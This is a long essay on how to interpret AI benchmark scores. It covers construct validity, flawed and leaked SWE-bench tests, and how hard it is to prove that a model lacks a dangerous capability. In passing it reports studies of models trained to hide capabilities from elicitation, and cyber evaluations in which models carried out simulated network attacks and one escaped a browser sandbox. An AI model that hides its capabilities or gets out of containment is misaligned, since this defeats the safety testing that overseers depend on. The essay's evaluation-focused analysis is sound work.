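score = capability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

Repeating a test reduces the random error but leaves the other effects in place. To infer the capability from the score, the tester has to assume, roughly, that the effects of wording cancel out across all the natural ways of phrasing a question. A benchmark usually has one phrasing per question, and the same few people often wrote them all, so the effects of its wording may not cancel out. Using the 20 versions is an attempt to bring them closer to cancelling. But nobody knows the full range of natural phrasings, so the tester also has to decide which versions to use.

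They then analysed the same kind of test results under four theories. The first takes capability to be average accuracy, and the second is item response theory. A third assumes a set of separate skills, and that a question needs all the skills assigned to it. The fourth connects the skills in a network, where having one may depend on another. (A fifth, which uses response times, they discuss but don't test, because a model's speed often depends more on the hardware than on the model.)

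The first two theories usually ranked the models in the same order but gave different distances between them. One Qwen model was equally accurate at recognizing members of a category and at spotting sarcasm, but its estimated ability was higher on the category task because those questions were harder. The last two theories gave different estimates of particular skills. When the skills were treated as separate, a model that recommended films badly had to be poor at social reasoning. The network added world knowledge as a skill, which could explain some of the bad recommendations, and the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly.

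No model had improved between those two estimates. Jo and Wilson do not claim that either is correct. They ask evaluators to publish a card that explains what a higher score is supposed to mean, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation were held fixed and whether another theory gives the same result. They answer the objection that benchmarks are only quick tools for engineers by saying that using even a quick tool means treating some variation as noise, and that people go on to use its scores for other purposes. The card would have to be quite detailed to cover everything that affected Astra's score, but it would have prevented the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%.

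### Whether the number belongs to the model

On one interpretation, all this evidence favours reading capability claims as descriptions of usable techniques. On this view, the 99.9% is the score for Astra used in a particular way, which includes keeping its reasoning and summarizing old turns. A full technique claim includes those settings in the way of working and the cost in the budget.

A defender of the measurement reading can reply that every measured quantity needs stated conditions. Water boils at 100°C at sea level and at a lower temperature on a mountain, but nobody concludes that the boiling point is a property of the boiling technique. A careful report should give the harness used to obtain a score, just as it would give the pressure for a boiling point. This is a good answer for a single score, but it is harder to apply to comparisons, as an invented example shows.

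| | First harness | Second harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Model B | 50% | 90% | 70% |

If the second harness had raised both models' scores by 20 points, B would have scored 70% with it, and A would have been 10 points ahead on either harness. Similarly, a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy still shows correctly who is heavier and by how much. If B had instead scored 73%, the two gains would have been unequal in percentage points but equal in log-odds, so expressing the scores in log-odds would make the shift uniform again.

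No change of scale can make the actual table fit an additive rule. Suppose each model has an ability, each harness adds the same amount of help to every model, and a higher total always means a higher score. A scores higher than B on the first harness, so A must have more ability, but B scores higher on the second, so B must have more ability, which is a contradiction. Luce and Tukey's theory includes both this test and double cancellation, but this one is simpler because it needs only two models and two harnesses. Jo and Wilson's formula has the same problem if the effect of context is the same for every model.

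Averaging doesn't settle which model is better either, because the two averages are equal and giving more weight to one harness puts A or B ahead, depending on the harness. Taking each model's best result favours B, but this compares the models only under the best known way of using each. If the scores are read as describing techniques, the results don't conflict, because each of the four pairings of model and harness is a separate technique. Someone who can use either harness should choose B with the second, while someone restricted to the first should choose A.

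The defender can still compare capability to boiling points, because the order of two liquids' boiling points can change with pressure. At normal atmospheric pressure, ethanol boils at about 78°C and benzene at about 80°C. At a tenth of that pressure, benzene boils at about 20°C and ethanol at about 29°C. Chemists still treat boiling points as real, but they give the pressure when they say which liquid's is lower. In the same way, A is better with the first harness and B with the second, and both results may be good measurements. But the measurement reading then can't support an unconditional claim that one model is more capable, which is the claim people usually want to make.

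The comparison with pressure also makes the problem look easier than it is. Pressure is a single number that a chemist can measure separately from the boiling point, and a few measurements are enough to predict a liquid's boiling point at other pressures. A harness is a program with many features, and no known formula predicts a model's score on a new harness from its scores on old ones. Until there is one, stating the conditions makes a reported score accurate but doesn't let anyone predict the score under other conditions. A user whose own software differs from both of ARC Prize's harnesses can't tell from the table how Astra would score with that software.

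Sol may have overtaken Claude Opus 5 when run with different settings, but the published scores are not enough to tell. On the official harness, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Sol 7.8%. OpenAI got 38.3% for Sol with its own settings, which The Decoder reported as a claim to have beaten Opus 5. But Sol's 38.3% came from the public games, while its 7.8% came from the official leaderboard, and nobody had run Opus 5 on those public games with settings chosen to suit it.

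ARC Prize now plans to publish results for both harnesses side by side. If most models rank the same with both, the ranking holds across at least this change of conditions, and someone who reads capability claims as measurements could reasonably call it a difference in capability. If many models change rank, a buyer would do better to consult the results for the harness they intend to use.

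## What makes a benchmark valid on each reading

Readers who know the harness and budget behind a score must still decide what the score is evidence for. Suppose a model repairs 81% of the faulty programs in a benchmark. A software firm may conclude that it can give the model its own bug reports, while a journalist concludes that the model is a good programmer. The score may be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for the other. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) therefore attaches validity to claims rather than to tests. In its example, success on Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can solve textbook linear algebra questions, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

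The claim about expert reasoning is harder to support because reasoning is a construct, which nobody observes directly. Psychologists have three main accounts of what would support such a claim.

### A network of laws

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) begins with fairly simple cases of validation. An employer who wants to predict how well people will do a job can compare their test scores with their later work. If the test is a sample of the work itself, such as typing a letter, the tester can define the full range of tasks and draw a fair sample from it. Neither method is enough for anxiety or intelligence, because no single outcome or set of tasks is accepted as the standard for them.

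Cronbach and Meehl proposed using theory instead. A construct belongs to what they called a nomological network, a set of laws that link it to other constructs and to observations. A test is a valid measure of the construct to the extent that its scores behave as those laws predict.

Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Using the test only to predict sweating requires no theory, but claiming that it measures proneness to anxiety requires ruling out other explanations, such as academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, high scorers should also seem tense to their friends and think less well under painful electric shocks. In the example, test scores correlate with these at 0.45 and 0.55. If it measured ambition, scores should vary with social class and career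 plans, but in the example they hardly do. Together, these results support the anxiety interpretation, although no single correlation would.

A network can also justify trusting a test over the standard that first supported it. Psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence scale because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements. Once enough other evidence supported the scale, they trusted a high score even when three teachers called the child stupid. Cronbach and Meehl compare this to how thermometers replaced the sense of touch as the standard for judging temperature.

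The main difficulty arises when two tests of the same construct don't correlate. Either test may be flawed, or the theory may be wrong, and the lack of correlation doesn't show which.

### From a score to its use

Samuel Messick and, after him, Michael Kane were less concerned with what a test measures than with whether people are entitled to the conclusions they draw from it. Kane sets out the reasoning as an argument with four steps:

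1. Scoring leads from what the test-taker did to a score.
2. Generalisation leads from the score on these tasks to the expected score on all tasks of the same kind.
3. Extrapolation leads from tasks of that kind to performance outside the test.
4. Decision leads from the expected performance to an action, such as hiring someone or buying a product.

Each step rests on assumptions that need their own evidence, and good evidence for one step can't make up for a gap in another.

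Messick also counted the consequences of using a test as part of its validity, and AI benchmarks have many consequences. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that leaderboards concentrate prestige and influence in well-funded laboratories and push research towards whatever the popular benchmarks reward. Critics of Messick reply that including such effects makes validity too broad for anyone to establish. A bathroom scale can be accurate even if using it makes people miserable. Bad consequences may be a reason to stop using a benchmark, but they don't make its scores wrong unless people change their behaviour to score well.

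### An attribute that causes the score

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden gave a simpler account in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). A test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand. Shoe size is not a valid test of children's reading because differences in reading ability don't cause differences in shoe size.

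But this account is demanding. To measure reasoning in a language model, a researcher must show that the model has something that counts as reasoning ability and that this ability produces the scores.

### Freiesleben's argument for networks

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account is the best one for language models, mainly by comparing it with the others. Researchers who study models' internal workings have found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition, but only fragments of anything like reasoning. A supporter of Borsboom's causal account could conclude that nobody can yet measure reasoning in a model. Freiesleben thinks this is too restrictive, because talking about capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do. The supporter could instead equate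 the capability with the behaviour, but that would mean giving up most of the causal account, since doing well on one set of tasks doesn't cause a model to do well on another.

Kane's account avoids the question of whether reasoning exists, but Freiesleben objects that it offers little help in saying what reasoning is. Kane himself accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network. Freiesleben therefore recommends designing the network before the benchmark, in four steps:

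1. Set out how the capability relates to tasks and to other capabilities. For reasoning, Freiesleben would start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. It places narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, under broad abilities such as reasoning, and the broad abilities under one general factor.
2. Build a benchmark for each task. Check that the questions are representative, that separate benchmarks for the same task agree, and that the scores predict any outcome people intend to use them for.
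3. Combine the task scores into a score for reasoning, and test many models. Their reasoning scores should correlate with their scores for working memory, for example, but not with those for emotional intelligence.
4. If the correlations don't match the theory, revise the benchmarks or the theory.

Borsboom objects that a network of relations rarely picks out one attribute, and that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben answers that a real causal structure would produce systematic correlations, so finding them is at least necessary. Even without such a structure, a good match would partly justify using the vocabulary of human psychology for models. People could then describe a model as "reasoning" because the word organises the data well, but it would remain open whether the model has an attribute that the benchmark measures.

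The fourth step is less secure than the others. Freiesleben advises researchers to suspect the benchmarks first, since benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible for a while, but if researchers always blame the benchmarks, no result could count against applying a theory of human abilities to models. Freiesleben mentions studies that suggest models may reason very well with very poor working memory, which the human theory doesn't predict. Changing the theory to fit these results would change what "reasoning" means, as Freiesleben admits. Yet the main reason for starting with the human theory was to keep the technical meaning close to the ordinary one.

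In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with a network, so the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. Freiesleben points out that it is much easier to give another hundred tests to a model than to a person.

### Fifty-three models on 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) carried out a large test of this kind, though without a full theory behind it. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as knowledge, reasoning or bias. They set aside four benchmarks that barely separated the best models from the middling ones and four where answer formatting distorted the results. They then compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

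If reasoning and knowledge are different capabilities, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark. In general they did not. Of the four capability concepts, only summarisation was distinct from the others. Desai and colleagues also predicted the models' answers to individual questions on pairs of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, and found that assuming a single ability worked almost as well as assuming two.

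Some benchmarks use multiple choice, some look for an exact answer in free text, and some have a language model grade the reply. Desai and colleagues found that sharing one of these formats predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they distinguished only between grading by a language model and all other formats, the effect of sharing a concept disappeared.

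They also found benchmarks that may not measure what they are labeled as measuring. In one question from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks did. This matters because BBQ is often the only bias benchmark reported in recent commercial releases.

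These findings don't prove that models lack separate capabilities for reasoning and knowledge. The open models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, so size may explain much of the overlap, as Kearns suspected of the general factor. Similarly, people ranging from toddlers to adults would rank nearly the same by height as by weight, although these are different quantities. Desai and colleagues say they did not remove the influence of general ability. But their method could detect a large enough difference. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that looked suspicious, and predicting the answers to both kinds of benchmark clearly required two traits. So the benchmarks may be valid for something, but a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence of reasoning in particular.

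### From SWE-bench Verified to a firm's bug reports

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems, and by February 2026 the best score on it was 80.9%. To illustrate Kane's steps, suppose a firm concludes from this score that the top model can fix most of the bugs the firm's customers report, and decides to give the model that job.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark works. Each problem comes from a bug that people reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. Many problems in the original benchmark were bad, so in 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and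 kept 500.

The scoring step assumes that the hidden tests pass good fixes and fail bad ones. To check this, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. It reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 have flawed tests that reject working solutions. The breakdown supports a slightly weaker claim. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct fix need not have. In 18.8%, they checked for things the problem description never mentioned, and 5.1% had various other faults. For example, the tests for one problem look for a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails.

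OpenAI audited problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% it found to be bad cannot be applied to the whole benchmark. Those bad problems number about 82, or 16% of the 500. If nobody could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only about 3 points above 80.9%. Because of how the problems were chosen, the audit also provides little evidence about how often the tests accept a bad fix.

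Generalisation is the step from these 500 problems to others like them. Chance alone makes a score of 80.9% on 500 problems uncertain by about 3.4 points either way. A more serious problem is that the models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per problem, and each could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identifier, produced the corrected code with the exact line numbers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI thought almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the version of the software that had introduced it. A model trained on the answers will probably do worse on fresh problems, but OpenAI gives no estimate of how much worse.

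Flawed tests lower the score and leaked answers raise it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Even if a model had a perfect score on well-described faults in popular Python projects, the firm would still have to extrapolate to its own code. That code may be private and in another language, and the firm's customers may describe faults badly, whereas OpenAI's reviewers removed badly described problems. The best evidence would be a trial on faults the firm has fixed since the model's training ended.

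The decision then depends on how much harm mistakes would do. A success rate of 95% may be too low for software that handles payments if nobody reviews the changes, while 30% may be enough if an engineer can reject a bad fix in a minute. OpenAI made a different decision on the same evidence. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to the news site NeuronFeed, a later OpenAI audit found that SWE-bench Pro was also seriously flawed, with about 30% of its 731 public tasks broken.

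### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often benchmarks have weaknesses of this sort. The study began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read these, kept the 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one, and answered a set of questions about each.

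| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence or an argument that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compares the results with those of similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compares the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

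Nearly half of the papers that gave a definition used a contested one, as often happens with a word like "harmlessness". In all, about 59% of the papers had either a contested definition or none. About 12% of the benchmarks drew all their questions from data that was easy to get rather than representative, and another 27% drew some of them that way. Bean and colleagues point out that this can hide a weakness. For example, school competitions that ban calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on their problems wouldn't predict how it does with large numbers.

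The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing about 76% of the time. Disagreement at this level could not plausibly turn 16% into a majority. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, such as OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified.

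Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations include measuring one thing at a time, testing for leaked answers and studying the errors that models make. They apply the recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and judge it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but are less satisfied with it as a test of logical reasoning. *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), an Oxford Internet Institute press release about the review, similarly says that doing well on multiple-choice medical exams doesn't show that a model has a doctor's expertise, because passing exams is a small part of what doctors do.

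### Validity for a technique

On the technique reading, a benchmark score doesn't have to reveal an attribute of the model. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) defend something close to this view in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*. They argue that people who build products need to know only whether a system performs their task, whatever abstract capabilities it has. They discuss a case in which a court held Air Canada liable after a chatbot promised a customer a discount the airline didn't offer. General benchmarks would hardly have predicted this failure, but a test based on the airline's own rules might have. Saxon and colleagues suggest using another model to play difficult customers, such as a stranded traveller or a child playing pranks, and checking each reply against those rules.

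If a capability claim states a usable technique, a benchmark is valid to the extent that its result supports a claim that specifies the system, way of working, budget, user's skill, result and check. Someone else must be able to repeat the procedure, which requires more than a model's name and a percentage. *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark for business systems, ties its results to the route by which a customer reaches a model rather than to the model's name. It audited 18 works and found no other capability benchmark that did this.

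The check must also detect real success, and a score alone can't show that it does. Suppose one technique fixes 80% of faults, and its tests reject 10% of good fixes and accept 5% of bad ones. Its score is 73%. Another technique fixes only 70% of faults, but its tests accept every good fix and 10% of bad ones, so its score is also 73%. If a firm installs every fix that passes, about 1.4% of the fixes it installs will be bad with the first technique and 4.1% with the second.

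SWE-bench Verified is also limited here because its hidden tests exist only for bugs that somebody has already fixed. A firm with a new bug has only its older tests and its engineers' judgement. So even with flawless tests, the benchmark would measure how often a model produces a good fix, but not how often the firm could tell a good fix from a bad one.

Finally, the technique must transfer to the user's own cases. The leading systems score above 90 on *IBIB*'s test of work with business documents, but far lower on a benchmark that uses real document collections. *IBIB* concludes that the two can't be measuring the same construct. It gives as the likely explanation that its own documents are synthetic, run to about 30 pages rather than tens of thousands, and always include the evidence needed for the answer. On the technique reading, the scores don't conflict, because the procedure works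 on short, complete files and fails more often on large archives. A firm should look at the benchmark whose documents resemble its own.

### Which questions about validity remain

Most established questions about validity apply on both readings, though some change meaning. Questions that concern only the attribute a score is meant to measure don't apply on the technique reading, because it involves no such attribute.

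| Question | On the measurement reading | On the technique reading |
|---|---|---|
| Does the grading accept good answers and reject bad ones? | Errors distort the measured value | Errors distort the success rate, and the user's own check needs testing as well |
| Are the tasks a fair sample? | Of everything the attribute covers | Of the cases the user will have |
| Had the model seen the answers? | The score may reflect memory instead of ability | The method may fail on new cases |
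| Could chance explain the result? | It limits how exact the value is | It limits how well the user can predict costs and failures |
| Do tests of the same attribute agree, and tests of different attributes diverge? | This is evidence of what the score measures | No longer applies |
| Does the attribute exist and cause the score? | Borsboom requires it | No longer applies |

Leaked answers matter on both readings, but for different reasons. On the measurement reading, a model that remembers a published fix hasn't shown that it can program. On the technique reading, someone who needs that fix can still get it from the model, but a firm with a new fault can't rely on the model's memory. Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that testers must validate a benchmark together with each system, because the same score can support different conclusions about systems that developers optimised differently.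 The technique reading already includes this condition, since each claim names its system.

Someone who drops attributes such as reasoning ability has less to go on when a model is given a new kind of job, and may have to run a new trial. Similarly, Cronbach and Meehl observed that a counsellor often has to predict how someone will behave in a situation nobody has studied, and can do so only by relying on a general construct such as anxiety. If measures of a few abilities predicted success on unfamiliar tasks well enough, they would save much of the work of running new trials. Zhou and colleagues' results with demand ratings suggest that such predictions are possible to some extent.

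The technique reading removes the construct from the model, but a construct also returns in the description of success whenever people can't simply see whether the job is done. It is easy to check whether a sum is correct, but "sound medical advice" and "an unbiased shortlist of job applicants" are abstract. Anyone who claims to have a technique for producing an unbiased shortlist needs a check for bias, and BBQ shows how easily such a check can measure something else.

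### Scores as rankings of methods

In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a 2026 workshop paper, Paul takes a position between the two readings. Paul thinks a report of "95% on Benchmark X" conflates two claims that need different evidence. The claim that some methods do better than others requires only that the benchmark be reliable, meaning that it ranks them in much the same order each time. The claim that a system has a capability requires success beyond questions like those in the benchmark.

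Paul derives a falsifiable prediction that rewording the questions while keeping their structure should leave the ranking intact, but changing their structure should make scores collapse. To test the first half, Paul used 264,761 paraphrased questions and compared the rankings of models within the same cohort. Kendall's tau stayed above 0.9, where 1 means that two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 means that they put every pair in opposite orders. With ten models, which form 45 pairs, a tau above 0.9 allows at most two pairs to switch order.

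This is strong evidence that rewording rarely changes rankings, although the exceptions can matter to someone choosing between two similar models. Jo and Wilson found that rewording reversed the order within two pairs of small models. Rankings also become unreliable when a benchmark gets too easy. According to *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), the top models on Math-500, a set of 500 maths problems, are within one percentage point of each other, while the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 3.4 points, so their order is mostly noise. *Benchmark2* (2026) points out that different benchmarks may rank the same models in conflicting orders, which repeated testing on a single benchmark wouldn't reveal.

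Models with perfect scores can still differ in reliability. Paul found two models that both scored 100% but differed about 40-fold in their sensitivity to paraphrasing. Users will put questions in their own words, so they have good reason to prefer the less sensitive model.

For the second half of the prediction, Paul cites two drops in scores, from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 and from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro. The ranking stayed the same on SWE-bench Pro. Paul's abstract doesn't name the systems, but the ARC figures appear to come from two different ones. Google reported 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses extra computing on each problem, while ARC Prize's paper originally gave 0.37% as the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Both SWE-bench figures match the scores Anthropic published for one model, Claude Mythos Preview.

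The drop in scores from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 also reflects both a change of task and a change of grading. ARC-AGI-2 counts solved puzzles, whereas ARC-AGI-3 penalizes extra actions quadratically, so a player who finished every level with ten times the baseline number of actions would score only 1%. Scores later rose, with GPT-6 Astra reaching 62.7% on the Standard harness. The drop is evidence that the success of systems of the time on ARC-AGI-2 didn't carry over to the new games, but it doesn't show how later systems would do.

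The fall in programming scores is a better comparison because it seems to involve one model, but both scores are hard to interpret. A score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified means solving about 470 of the 500 problems. OpenAI's audit found only 418 without a known flaw, so the model must have solved at least 50 or so that OpenAI had described as extremely difficult or impossible. The model may have guessed what some of those tests required, but leaked answers are an obvious possible explanation. Some of the failures on SWE-bench Pro may also have come from its broken tasks. The 16-point drop could therefore reflect any mix of leaked answers, bad tests and harder problems.

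Paul's proposal to label each claim by its type and match the evidence to it is sensible and would prevent many exaggerations, but reliability alone supports only a very narrow kind of ranking. Suppose one company trained its model on the projects in SWE-bench Verified and another deliberately excluded them. The first model might score higher every time, however the tasks were reworded, because it had memorized the fixes. The ranking would be perfectly reliable, and correct about which model scores higher on the benchmark, but anyone using it to decide which model is better at fixing programs would still need evidence of validity.

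## Claims that a system cannot do a task

Many of the capability claims that matter most for safety are negative. For example, a developer that has promised extra safeguards for dangerous models may release a model without them on the grounds that it cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon. On the technique reading, such a claim is much harder to support than a positive one, because it means that no technique works. A single repeatable technique is enough to show that a system can do a task. Nobody can try every prompt, tool and course of further training, so failing to find a working technique doesn't prove that none exists.

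If capability claims state measured quantities, claims that a system can or cannot do a task need the same kind of evidence. "This model cannot add eight-digit numbers" then means that its accuracy is below some cut-off under stated conditions, and a few hundred sums can establish that as firmly as they could establish the opposite. The claim was true of GPT-3.5 when the numbers were written as plain digits, but adding commas was a technique that worked. People may mistake a low score under one set of conditions for evidence that no way of using the model works.

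Some claims that a system cannot do a task can be proved without searching for a prompt that makes it succeed. If a model has no information about a safe's four-digit code, no prompt can give it a better than 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the code first time. This argument depends on the missing information, so it may not apply to a model that fails to plan a cyberattack, which may have all the information it needs.

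### What failed attempts rule out

Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts at a task and every one fails. If the true chance of success is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run of failures would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 attempts the bound is about 9.5%, so 30 straight failures are compatible with a success rate as high as one in eleven. The last column of the table uses the 1.7% success rate that Irregular found in its cryptography challenge.

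| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of seeing no success if the true rate is 1.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 84% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 60% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 18% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.6% |

Irregular counts that challenge as practically solved, but a tester who stopped after 30 runs would more likely than not have reported that the model couldn't solve it.

Whether a bound is low enough depends on how many times someone can try. At a success rate of 2%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. A bound of 3% would be low enough for a bank whose system locks after three failures, but not for one whose attackers can keep trying unnoticed.

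The bound also applies only to the prompt, harness and budget that the tester used. With 3,000 failures instead of 30, it falls to 0.1%, but the tester still knows nothing about how well a different prompt would work. Trying 30 different prompts once each doesn't solve this, because a user needs only the best prompt. If the prompts were a random sample of those that users might type, 30 failures would limit the average success rate across such prompts to 9.5%, but a rare prompt that the sample missed could still succeed almost every time.

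### Absent, partial and robust capabilities

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, distinguish three claims: that a capability is completely absent from a model, that it is partially present, and that it is robustly present. They complain that researchers settle such questions informally. One group reports that a model passes a test, and another finds surprising failures or shows that the questions allowed a shortcut. Anwar and colleagues want something more rigorous, especially for claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. One of their proposals is to write capability claims in this form:

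f|_A ≈ g

Here f is the model, g is a function that does the task correctly, such as addition, and A is a set of inputs. The formula means that the model's outputs are close to the correct ones for inputs in A.

GPT-3.5's addition with plain digits is an example of a partial capability. The formula roughly holds if A contains only pairs of long numbers whose sum has no more digits than the numbers do, and it fails if A contains pairs whose sum has an extra digit. A capability is robust if the formula holds when A covers all the relevant inputs, and absent if the formula doesn't hold on any set of useful size.

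Stating which inputs were tested prevents some false disputes, since two groups that tested different sets may both be right. Proving that a model lacks a capability is still difficult. Anwar and colleagues hope that mathematical guarantees could extend a result from tested inputs to nearby ones, but a claim of absence covers every way of putting the task to the model, including ways nobody has thought of. Their open research questions include how to prove that a model lacks a capability without testing it on every possible input.

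Anwar and colleagues also propose looking inside the model for circuits, which are parts of the network that carry out a particular computation. On this view, a model is capable of addition if it contains a circuit that can add, even if that circuit is never active. A method that reliably found every such circuit could support a claim that a model lacks a capability, with no need to search through prompts. It might also show in advance what further training could bring out. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that technical problems currently limit this approach.

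### When failed elicitation is good evidence

An unclear prompt or safety training may hide a model's abilities, so testers use elicitation to bring them out. But Anwar and colleagues warn that prompting and further training cannot rigorously show that a model lacks a capability.

Failure to elicit a capability is evidence that no working technique exists, and the evidence is stronger when the search was more likely to find such a technique if there was one. For example, if a tester starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a working technique exists, and the search would find it 80% of the time, failure lowers that chance to about 17%. If the search would find it only 30% of the time, failure lowers the chance only to about 41%. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested elicitation methods on models trained to hide a capability and found that the methods differ greatly in how much of it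 they recover. A report that a model "could not" do something is therefore hard to interpret unless it describes how the testers searched.

A thorough search can also produce the opposite error, crediting a system with an ability that the prompt supplied. Anwar and colleagues point out that a model that can add can learn to multiply from a prompt that explains and demonstrates the whole method, which leaves it unclear whether the prompt revealed an ability or created one. If the claim is read as describing a usable technique, the system can multiply either way, but the instructions and the user's skill are part of the claim. This matters for dangerous tasks, because someone who can write out every step of making a weapon has little need of the model.

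### A simulated attack on a network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) words its positive findings more strongly than its negative ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. With a limit of 100 million tokens, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten.

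AISI concludes that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems on its own once it has access to the network. This claim is about what one way of using the model can achieve, and three successes are good evidence for it even though they leave the success rate very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%). The words "at least" allow for better results, which AISI expects from larger budgets. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI says it can't be sure how the model would do against well-defended systems.

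The same model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the simulation's ordinary computer systems, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. This caution was justified, because in AISI's report from the following month, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10 (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). According to The Decoder, no model had passed Cooling Tower before.

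The two results are consistent, since the newer version is a different system. The second result shows that "no model can do this" may stay true only briefly. Three successes after none would not, by themselves, be strong evidence that the newer version was better at this task. Suppose each version had ten attempts and a true success rate of 15%. The first version would have a 20% chance of no successes, and the second would have an 18% chance of at least three.

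### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, had reached this threshold.

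"Cannot rule out" means that OpenAI's tests had not justified a claim of inability, which is weaker than saying that Astra could do these things. OpenAI nevertheless paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Acting on the weaker claim is sensible, because a company that waited for proof of ability would add safeguards only after somebody had demonstrated the danger. Anthropic had taken a similar approach with Claude Opus 4, releasing it under stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with certain weapons (*System card*, 2025).

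The approach needs a standard for how much evidence is enough. Searching for a capability can never completely rule it out, so without such a standard every model would need the strongest safeguards.

OpenAI's wording became firmer as evidence accumulated. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentioned preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of a browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a browser's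 protective sandbox and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

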